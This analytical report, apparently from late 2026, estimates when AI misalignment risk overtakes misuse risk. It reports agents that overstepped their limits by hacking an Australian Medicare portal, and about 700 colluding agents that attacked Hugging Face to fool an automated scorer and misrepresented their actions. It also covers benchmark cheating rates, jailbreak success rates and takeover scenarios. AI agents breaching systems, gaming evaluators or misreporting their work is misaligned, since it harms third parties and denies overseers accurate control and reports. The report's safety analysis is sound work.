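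AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) notes that the testers disabled the models' safeguards against hacking in these experiments, so the public versions may behave differently. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the network also had no security team defending it, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

*AI 2027* has made fairly accurate predictions about hacking. Kokotajlo and colleagues predicted a score of 85% on the Cybench exercises for late 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview had almost reached the maximum. They predicted a model for January 2027 that hacks nearly as well as the best humans. GPT-6.2 Astra may already be close to that level, though a fair comparison would need results from human experts on the same network.

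### Attacks by people using AI

Cyberattacks increased more slowly than the ability to find software flaws. In September 2026, the journalist Alexander Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that software makers were issuing patches at record rates, but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. On 3 November, the head of the NCSC warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. Martin reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) that experts had still not seen attackers exploit flaws as fast as they were being found.

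Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The statements are compatible if these attacks were still a small share of the total. Organisations in several sectors had reported incidents, and attackers had reportedly used one of the hacking frameworks involved to breach the European Commission.

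The attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, and AI mainly made their attacks faster, more persistent and cheaper. The NCSC attributed much of this to hacking software that anyone can combine with "cheap, capable open models" or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

States have also misused AI. The blogger foxphilip notes in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report treated AI hacking as largely hypothetical in 2025, while the 2026 edition described real cases, including partly autonomous cyberattacks by state-level groups.

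Officials expect worse attacks than these. In November, NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

### Was the 2023 prediction right?

Amodei was broadly right about capability. By July 2026, AI had become good enough for people to misuse it in serious cyberattacks. His date for biology, his main concern, may have been slightly early. At the start of his period, the best models gave novices modest help at most with practical laboratory work. In January 2026, he still described models as approaching the point where they could guide a non-specialist through making a weapon.

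The trial can't show whether AI had reached that point by July 2026, because the models it used were about a year old by then. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons can't show this either, because the company deliberately acts early. The public evidence supports, at most, the claim that AI was close to doing what Amodei predicted at about the time he predicted it.

The prediction about harm remains largely untested. Amodei warned about how many people could attack if companies added no guardrails, and companies had since added some. AI leaders were still describing an AI-made pathogen as a future danger in June and July 2026, so a large attack had evidently not happened by then, though there may have been failed attempts or ones the authorities kept secret.

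### Agents that broke into outside systems

Misalignment also produced serious incidents in 2026. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that in June an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics and accessed public and non-public files. The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said he did not believe the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the agent might have compromised three other government systems.

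In July, during a test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for a total of six days. Two worked for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the third was Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Their report is Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

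Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, gave a more personal account in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them communicated, and 700 worked together on the attack. On the message board that the investigators mainly studied, agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

Cotra had assumed that the agents were trying to get the test answers, but they already had a way to do that. They believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained them, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face did so to learn more about the scorer so that they could fool it. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. The investigators also found that agents had misrepresented their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts.

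Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that Anthropic and OpenAI models had attacked "real people and organizations" during the AI Security Institute's tests. Models from Google and Meta also reached real systems in security tests that summer.

These breaches were far smaller than the misalignment catastrophes in the forecasts. Amodei's September warning about a swarm was for 2027, so it is too early to check.

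### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often AI agents break rules in ordinary work, which dramatic incidents don't reveal. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table adds figures for four models from a news report on the tracker, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

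| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The company whose agents attacked Hugging Face had the lowest rates of cheating four months later. This somewhat supports Barak's view that developers can reduce misalignment, because models with similar abilities can evidently cheat at different rates. But even at a rate of 0.8%, about 8,000 of every million runs would include cheating.

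A low rate on ordinary tasks may also be a poor guide to behaviour elsewhere. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Every action was simulated, and the testers had turned off the classifiers meant to block such behaviour. AISI had also found cheating in all of its tests of AI ability, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*.

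Users report mostly minor problems. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified public complaints about AI agents. An AI classifier labelled 43% of them as overeagerness and rated 3.4% as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm. People are more likely to post about an agent that deletes their files than about one that works properly, so these figures can't show how common misbehaviour is.

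### Two readings of the incidents

One reading is that misalignment has arrived earlier than expected. Amodei's 2023 testimony gave a date for large-scale misuse but none for misalignment. By July 2026, hundreds of agents had attacked a company without anyone asking them to, while the NCSC dated the marked rise in AI-assisted attacks only from September.

Misuse came first in hacking, since the 2026 safety report had described attacks by state-level groups months before the Medicare breach. Misalignment looks early mainly in comparison with biology. It also looks early compared with *AI 2027*, in which Agent-3, a model that is misaligned but not scheming, appears in March 2027.

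Cotra thinks the Hugging Face attack was far more severe than earlier public incidents, in which single agents typically edited a test or opened a forbidden answer file. Compared with those, she writes, it "feels like it’s more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". The 50% figure describes how far AI behaviour has moved, not a probability. She expects that by about February 2027, agents will probably be able to run covertly inside an AI company for a long time. She finds it plausible that this could lead to control of the company and eventually to a takeover.

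The other reading is that the agents were too persistent. A reader of Cotra's post suggested that they were trying very hard to complete their task, and that communicating, hiding information and influencing the evaluator helped them do it. Barak's idea of bounded misalignment is similar. An agent that pursues a high score has no obvious reason to seek lasting control over the world. Cotra says the agents were not trying very hard to be sneaky and mainly aimed to fool the automated scorer.

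Persistence at assigned tasks doesn't explain all of the agents' behavior, though. Some risked failing their own tasks for the sake of the group, and Cotra also saw agents try to improve the whole swarm's abilities when this did nothing for their own task.

On both readings, the attack counts as misalignment under Shah and colleagues' definition, because the agents knowingly acted against their developer's intent. The readings differ on what happens as AI becomes more capable. If agents only cheat on their current task, the danger depends on what people ask them to do and how much access the agents have. If cooperation and concealment become goals that persist across tasks, misalignment risk could grow much faster. The incidents are good evidence that agents will break rules on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that they will seek power.

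Greenblatt expects severe misalignment to become plausible well before AI takeover becomes likely. The events of 2026 fit that order, so the crossover could still be some way off.

### Why the record is a poor measure of risk

The record of misuse partly reflects how well safeguards work. Gray Swan also tests how often a single attempt gets past a model's protections against helping with biological weapons, and found rates of 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 24 times would have about an even chance of getting past Astra's protections at least once. Attackers who expect refusals or monitoring may never try, so incidents could be rare even if the risk would be high without safeguards.

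Several of the misalignment incidents happened during tests of hacking ability, where developers had asked the models to attack something. Comparing the counts of misuse and misalignment incidents would therefore mean comparing misuse under safeguards with misalignment in settings that encourage hacking.

Companies also choose what to disclose. The Australian public learned of the June breach only in late September, and Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive about the delay. Greenblatt's (2026) short summary of the Hugging Face report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, notes that OpenAI chose which week the investigators covered. Cotra could not rule out that agents had achieved more after that week. Misuse is probably even harder to count, because attackers don't publish their conversations with a model and victims may not know that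 AI was involved.

A few years without a catastrophe are very weak evidence about the size of a small annual risk. Righetti estimated a 1% annual chance that lone attackers with AI's help would start an epidemic. If that is right, the chance of three years without one is 97%, compared with 99.7% if the true figure is 0.1%. Three years without an epidemic therefore favour the lower figure by only about 1.03 to 1, and it would take roughly 120 such years to favour it by 3 to 1. Even at 13% a year, the top of Righetti's range, there is a 66% chance of three years without an epidemic.

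## How the crossover moves with timelines and other assumptions

The published estimates of misuse and misalignment risk start from such different assumptions that averaging them would be meaningless. In the table, "implied" means that the author never gives a crossover, but one follows from the author's other statements.

| Source | Axis | Measure of risk | Safeguards assumed | Takeoff speed | Open-weight models | Crossover |
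|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's 2026 essays | Years, and "powerful AI" | Onset, without probabilities | Depend on companies and governments | Fast, because AI helps to build its successors | Absent from the January essay | Not stated, but misuse begins first |
| Shah and colleagues | Capability, with 2030 as a planning date | Severe harm, without probabilities | The paper's own proposals | Smooth relative to inputs, perhaps sudden in years | Defences assume the developer holds the weights | Not stated |
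| *AI 2027* | Months | None (one best-guess story) | Company safeguards, too weak for Agent-4 | Very fast | Mentioned early, then absent | Implied, around September 2027 |
| *AI 2040* | Years | None (a recommendation) | Treaty and heavy monitoring | Slow by agreement | Companies keep weights private | Implied if there is no deal |
| Karnofsky | Stages around transformative AI | Chance of takeover, between 10% and 90% | A fairly careful company | Very fast | Not central | Implied by the first transformative systems |
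| Greenblatt | AI R&D multiplier | Equivalent chance of takeover | Basically none | Left open | Not covered | Not stated, and no misuse figure |
| Saeri and colleagues | Years, to 2030 | Cumulative probability | Two versions, with and without new safeguards | Left to each expert | Left to each expert | Not stated, but misuse slightly ahead |
| Centre for Future Generations, "Decentralised Mayhem" | Years, to 2029 | None (a story) | Defences that arrive after the attacks | Slow | Central | Implied not to happen by 2029 |
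| Barak | No dates | None | AI that monitors AI | Continuous | Keep improving, so refusals only buy time | May never happen |
| Ngo | AI as tool, then as agent | None | None | Left open | Might help defenders against states | Denied |

Ngo rejects the idea of a crossover because he thinks misuse and misalignment risks look nearly identical once AIs are agents. Among the others, Greenblatt and the experts in the Delphi study give the most precise figures, but these can't be compared directly. Greenblatt estimates the risk at a given level of capability, regardless of when AI reaches it, while the experts estimated the risk up to 2030 without assuming a particular level of capability.

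The column on open-weight models has the most gaps. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, points out that Amodei's January essay never mentions open models in nearly 20,000 words. The February essay argues that nearly all of Amodei's defences assume malicious people can't get a model's weights. Filters and customer checks can't protect a model that people run on their own computers.

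The essay's author estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that is right, an estimate that assumes good safeguards against misuse holds for only about 6 to 12 months after a dangerous ability first appears. After that, the unmitigated figure applies to anyone with enough hardware.

Kokotajlo replied that superintelligent AIs would catch terrorists who used an old open model. The essay's author objects that this would require near-worldwide surveillance by about 2028, which *AI 2027* never describes and no country could realistically impose on all the others. If Kokotajlo is right, misuse risk falls sharply after superintelligence, but it may keep rising if the essay's author is right.

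### A crossover on Greenblatt's scale

Greenblatt's figures are the only ones that show misalignment risk growing with capability, so they are the best starting point for calculating the crossover. The calculation below is this report's own, and it uses an assumed figure for misuse risk and a curve to fill in the capability levels between his estimates.

In the Redwood Research essay, the risk rises from 0.25% at 3x to about 5% at 10x, so it grows 20-fold while the multiplier grows 3.33-fold. A power curve through both points has an exponent of ln 20 ÷ ln 3.33, or about 2.5:

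misalignment risk = 0.25% × (multiplier ÷ 3)^2.5

On this curve, each doubling of the multiplier makes the risk between five and six times as large. Suppose misuse risk stays as bad as a 1% chance of takeover. Misalignment risk has to quadruple from its level at 3x to match it, which happens when the multiplier reaches 3 × 4^(1/2.5), or about 5.2x.

| Misuse risk, as an equivalent chance of takeover | Multiplier at the crossover |
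|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.1x (extrapolated below 3x) |
| 0.5% | 4.0x |
| 1% | 5.2x |
| 2% | 6.9x |

Raising the estimate of misuse risk from 0.5% to 2% moves the crossover from a multiplier of 4.0x to 6.9x, or about 0.8 doublings. That delays the crossover by roughly 10 months if the multiplier doubles every year, and by 5 months if it doubles every six months. The fourfold increase has only a modest effect because the curve is steep.

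The 1% is a high figure because it already includes severity. It could mean a 1% chance of an attack that kills everyone, or a 16% chance of one that kills 500 million people. Someone who expects a 1% chance of a misuse catastrophe but considers it only a tenth as bad as a takeover should use 0.1%, which moves the crossover from 5.2x to about 2.1x. If the catastrophe is a hundredth as bad, the curve gives a multiplier below 1x, meaning misalignment would be the larger risk even before AI sped up research. However, the curve is unreliable that far below Greenblatt's lowest estimate.

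The curve also fails at high multipliers. It reaches a 100% chance of takeover at about 33x, below the 50x multiplier of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Between 3x and 10x, the choice of curve matters less. A straight line through Greenblatt's two points puts the 1% crossover at 4.1x, and an exponential curve puts it at 6.2x.

The assumption that misuse risk stays flat is more doubtful. Suppose instead that it is 1% at 3x and rises from there. If it grows in proportion to the multiplier, the crossover moves from 5.2x to 7.6x. If it grows with the square of the multiplier, the crossover moves to about 51x, where the curve no longer makes sense. If it grows as steeply as misalignment risk, no crossover occurs. Martin's list of later weapons is one reason to expect some growth, and counting seizures of power as misuse, as Amodei does, is a reason to expect a lot of it.

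Greenblatt's percentages aren't annual, so they have to be compared with the misuse risk over the whole time that the most capable AIs are at a given level. The comparison therefore depends on the pace of progress. If AI passes through each level twice as fast, terrorists have half as long to use AI at that level, so a 1% misuse risk per level becomes about 0.5%. Misalignment risk per level might hardly change, if it depends mainly on what the AIs are like and how much access companies give them.

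Faster progress would bring the crossover closer by lowering the multiplier at which it happens and by getting to that multiplier sooner. When the multiplier doubles every year, it takes about 10 months to rise from 3x to the crossover at 5.2x. When it doubles every six months, the crossover is at 4.0x and takes only two and a half months to reach. Doubling the pace therefore cuts the wait to about a quarter. This is probably the extreme case, since a misaligned AI also needs time to do damage.

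### How fast progress can reverse the order

Attackers who get hold of a capable AI still need time to prepare an attack, especially one that requires laboratory work. If AI progresses quickly, misalignment can therefore become dangerous before anyone has carried out the attack that an earlier model made possible.

Suppose that an AI capable of helping terrorists appears today, that they need nine months to use it, and that dangerous misalignment requires two further, equal steps in capability. If each step takes s months, misuse comes first by 2s − 9 months.

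| Months per step | Misuse harm possible | Misalignment harm possible | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Month 9 | Month 24 | Misuse, by 15 months |
| 6 | Month 9 | Month 12 | Misuse, by 3 months |
| 4 | Month 9 | Month 8 | Misalignment, by 1 month |

The order of the two catastrophes reverses when the step from one model to the next takes less than four and a half months. The rows differ only in the length of that step, with the same assumptions about the AIs and the terrorists. Two forecasters could therefore agree on every capability threshold and still disagree about which catastrophe to expect first.

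Public data give a rough idea of how long a step might take. The newsletter Understanding AI lists METR's estimates of the longest software tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human programmer would need. The estimates are 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The first tenfold increase took 21 months. At the rate of improvement from o1 to Claude Opus 4.6, the next took about 11 months. If a tenfold increase counts as one step, this speedup shrinks misuse's lead in the example from 33 months to 13.

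Progress in programming may exaggerate the change, however. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* traces a clear speed-up to the first reasoning models in 2024, but cautions that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have improved at the same rate. If laboratory biology is one of those tasks, the abilities that terrorists need could arrive late while those needed for AI research arrive early, which would further shorten misuse's lead over misalignment.

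The example fits hacking much less well, because an attacker with a capable model might need weeks rather than nine months. If the delay is one month and each step takes four months, misuse still comes first by seven months. So the reversal applies mainly to biological attacks, and the events of 2026 don't contradict it, since misuse did come first in hacking.

The example also assumes that terrorists get each model as soon as it exists. In practice, companies use new models internally first, and people who want a model without safeguards may have to wait for an open one. That wait would delay misuse but not misalignment, because a misaligned model can begin to do harm on the day its developer first uses it. If two steps still take 24 months, misuse's lead falls from 15 months to 9 when open models lag by 6 months, and to 3 when they lag by 12. If two steps take 12 months, misalignment comes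 first, by 3 months with a 6-month lag and by 9 months with a 12-month lag.

But misaligned AIs may also need time. In *AI 2027*, three months pass between Agent-4's first scheming and humanity's last plausible chance to keep control. Adding those three months to the example would put misuse ahead again by two months if each step takes four months.

### METR's measurement of progress at Anthropic

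The best evidence about the current pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees, and concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Amodei published his September call for a slowdown while this assessment was under way (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

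Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main measurement, which uses Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR found that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure for overall progress were nearer 1.3 or 3.

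Other choices change the result quite a lot. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that different ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other companies' models reduces the estimate to 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check part of the conclusion.

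METR's range is wide enough to change the order in the example above. Suppose that a step took 12 months at the old pace.

| Speed-up | Months per step | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 9.2 | Misuse, by 9 months |
| 2x | 6 | Misuse, by 3 months |
| 3x | 4 | Misalignment, by 1 month |

A speed-up of about 2.7 times would produce a tie, as would one that keeps growing, for example if the first step took six months and the next took three. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from increasing over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AIs build their successors without people, less than a year away. He also quotes a more gradual extrapolation by Benjamin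 Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x during 2026. This doesn't discredit Greenblatt's risk figures, because someone can misjudge when AI will triple the speed of research and still be right about how dangerous it will be at that point. A surprise of this kind changes the date of the crossover but not the capability level at which it happens.

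### What a multiplier measures

METR's factor of two and Greenblatt's scale may measure different things, so putting the factor directly onto the scale could mislead. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers.

If better algorithms normally account for half of AI progress, as *AI 2027* assumes, they have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast. Cotra thinks 2.5 to 3 times is reasonable, but uses 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up is due to AI.

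Algorithmic progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. In the simple model Cotra uses, progress is proportional to the square root of each. If computing power is fixed, her range of 2 to 3 times faster discovery therefore takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. She raises her guess to about 10 times because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, leaving harder ones. Anthropic's staff report a similar figure, about 12, for their own work with internal models.

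Cotra compares a factor of 10 in labour to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside, which is different from each researcher having a team of ten.

| What the multiplier measures | Anthropic in autumn 2026 | Misalignment risk on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Overall AI progress | 2x | 0.09% (extrapolated) |
| Algorithmic progress | 2–3x | 0.09–0.25% |
| Researchers' labour | about 10x | 5% |

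With misuse risk at 1%, misalignment would already be the larger risk if Greenblatt's multiplier referred to labour. If it referred to algorithmic progress, as the multiplier in *AI 2027* does, Anthropic would be at or below 3x and the crossover would not have happened yet. The second reading seems more natural, since Greenblatt writes about speeding up AI research rather than researchers.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) weakly supports that reading. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, although it thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold. "Low" fits a 0.25% chance of takeover better than a 5% chance. But METR judged the models as Anthropic used them, with some safeguards, while Greenblatt assumed almost none.

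If 3x is right for late October 2026, misalignment would overtake a 1% misuse risk around August 2027 with doubling every year, or around the end of March 2027 with doubling every six months. These dates shouldn't be treated as forecasts. They combine METR's uncertain measurement of one company with Greenblatt's rough guesses and an invented figure for misuse risk.

Measuring labour directly is difficult too. Kwa, a METR researcher, has tried to infer how much AI speeds up Anthropic's researchers from how much more code they produce. If other work is a strict bottleneck, faster programming can increase code output only up to a limit. For example, a researcher who used to spend half the day on other work could at most double their output. A larger increase would suggest that AI had sped up the other work as well. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more progress. One reader commented that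 AI let their company test product ideas more cheaply, although the company found good ones about as often as before. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

### Delays to training and deployment

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that Amodei wanted the time to improve security and alignment and that no particular incident prompted the decision. The delay applies to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that this stage will start in January at the earliest.

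Amodei committed Anthropic, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project estimated the effects of this delay and of two longer-lasting policies.

| Policy | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
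|---|---|---|
| Waiting 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Waiting 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The project's median estimate is that the six-week pause in pretraining delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's research continues during the pause. Waiting periods have a larger effect because they interrupt the process by which each model helps build the next. Even so, the estimate for 60 to 90 days generously assumes that the rule covers every small improvement to a model, and Lifland describes the uncertainty as high.

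In the fastest version of the earlier example, misalignment becomes dangerous in month 8 and misuse in month 9. If the last step is the full automation of AI research, a 60- to 90-day waiting period would delay dangerous misalignment until about month 10, so misuse would come first again. A 14-day period would only narrow the gap to two weeks, and the pause in pretraining would make almost no difference.

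Six weeks of safety work could matter more than the delay. On Greenblatt's curve with yearly doubling, postponing the crossover by three days has the same effect as reducing misalignment risk at every level by about 1.4%. If Anthropic used the time to make its models 2% less dangerous, the crossover would therefore move by more than three days. The AI Futures Project's estimate doesn't include this benefit because it covers only capabilities.

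Amodei still rejects a full stop to AI development. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States tries to negotiate a slowdown with China. He doubts a year or two would be enough to make superintelligence safe, and he thinks America's lead over China is much too short to allow a longer delay without a deal like the one in *AI 2040*.

A longer delay also gives terrorists more time to use existing models. In the example, the delay increases the amount by which misuse risk exceeds misalignment risk, and the cumulative risk of misuse keeps rising over the added years. So if misuse became the larger risk again, that would not be evidence that slowing down had failed.

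### Safeguards that reduce one risk and raise the other

All of these calculations treat misuse and misalignment risk as independent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that the two risks are often linked, because some methods of aligning AI also make it easier to misuse. Their argument is about AI that surpasses humans at practically all intellectual work.

They argue that a would-be dictator needs an AI that will follow the dictator's wishes through the many steps of a plan to seize power, and that an AI with goals of its own would be too unreliable. Making AI do what its operators want removes the danger that it will take over, but it also removes an obstacle for operators who want to take over themselves.

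Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept that this isn't true by definition. An AI that gave proper weight to everyone's interests would not help one group dominate the rest. But whoever controls the model can use the same training methods to give it different goals.

One common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. Companies use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to terrorists, since a model that lies or ignores instructions is a poor assistant. Training a model to be harmless is meant to stop it from helping them, but users find ways around this training, and a small amount of further training can undo it.

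How much a method adds to misuse risk depends on who can use it. Anyone who can chat with a model can try to jailbreak it. Retraining it requires more access, and directly altering its internal activity requires the weights. Open-weight models let everyone use all three methods, so a risk that mostly concerns developers becomes one that concerns the whole public. But Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also see a danger in letting only a few people control powerful models, since those people could use them to seize power.

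Making AI less able to act on its own makes it less likely to try to take over, but may also make it less able to resist misuse. A superhuman AI that firmly wanted to resist misuse would probably succeed, while an AI without goals can't resist at all. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung limit this point to very advanced AI. Today's agents are easier to hijack than ordinary chatbots and can do more damage if hijacked.

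The trade-off can move the crossover considerably. In the case where misuse risk is 1% and the crossover is at 5.2x, an alignment method that halved misalignment risk without changing misuse risk would move the crossover to 6.9x. If it also doubled misuse risk, the crossover would move to about 9.1x.

It would be a mistake to read that as good news. At 5.2x, the two risks originally added up to 2%. With the new method, misalignment risk falls to 0.5% and misuse risk rises to 2%, for a total of 2.5%. The crossover comes much later, and the world at 5.2x is more dangerous than before. (These figures are invented. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung give no probabilities.)

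The two philosophers also look for measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other. They think slowing a race between companies or countries, requiring outside tests and making companies liable for harm would mostly reduce both. Research on robustness, which aims to keep an AI's behaviour stable on unusual or hostile inputs, could make models harder to jailbreak without making them more obedient. But an AI with bad goals would then be harder to correct.

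They add that society has more influence over misuse than over a sudden takeover. Police, laws and restrictions on laboratory supplies can stop a terrorist but, by assumption, not an AI that is already powerful enough to defeat humanity. Stopping more terrorists would therefore make the crossover come earlier, but total risk would still fall, unlike in the example of the alignment method that helps terrorists.

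### Which assumptions matter most

The table ranks the assumptions by how far they move the crossover from 5.2x. The figures in months are calculated by assuming that the multiplier doubles every year, except those for the treaty and the delays at the bottom, which come from the AI Futures Project.

| Change in assumption | Effect on the crossover |
|---|---|
| Misuse risk grows as steeply as misalignment risk, for example because it includes seizures of power | It never happens |
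| A treaty delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 | Up to a decade later, or never |
| Anthropic's models count as 10x in autumn 2026 instead of 3x | 21 months earlier |
| A misuse catastrophe is a tenth as bad as a takeover | 16 months earlier |
| Safeguards remove 90% of misalignment risk and no misuse risk | 16 months later |
| Misuse risk is 2% instead of 0.5% | 10 months later |
| Risk grows by a constant percentage per unit of the multiplier, instead of in a straight line | 7 months later |
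| Companies wait 60–90 days before using new models for research | About 2 months later |
| Anthropic delays pretraining by six weeks | 2–3 days later |

The assumptions that move the crossover most are mostly about definitions and politics. Whether a president who uses AI to seize power counts as a misuser matters more than whether misuse risk is 0.5% or 2%, although experts put far more work into the percentages. The choice among the four measures of risk also has one of the largest effects. Comparing probabilities without weighting them by severity can move the crossover by 16 months or more.

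The table has no row for the pace of progress because pace changes most of the other rows. If the multiplier doubles every six months, the 21 months fall to about 10 and the 16 months fall to 8. Disagreements about risk then move the crossover date by fewer months, and a two-month delay matters relatively more. The result for a 90% reduction in misalignment risk calls for caution because it puts the crossover at about 13x, above the highest multiplier for which Greenblatt gives a figure.

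Assumptions can also cancel out. Someone who considers a misuse catastrophe a tenth as bad as a takeover, but expects safeguards to remove nine-tenths of misalignment risk, is back at 5.2x.
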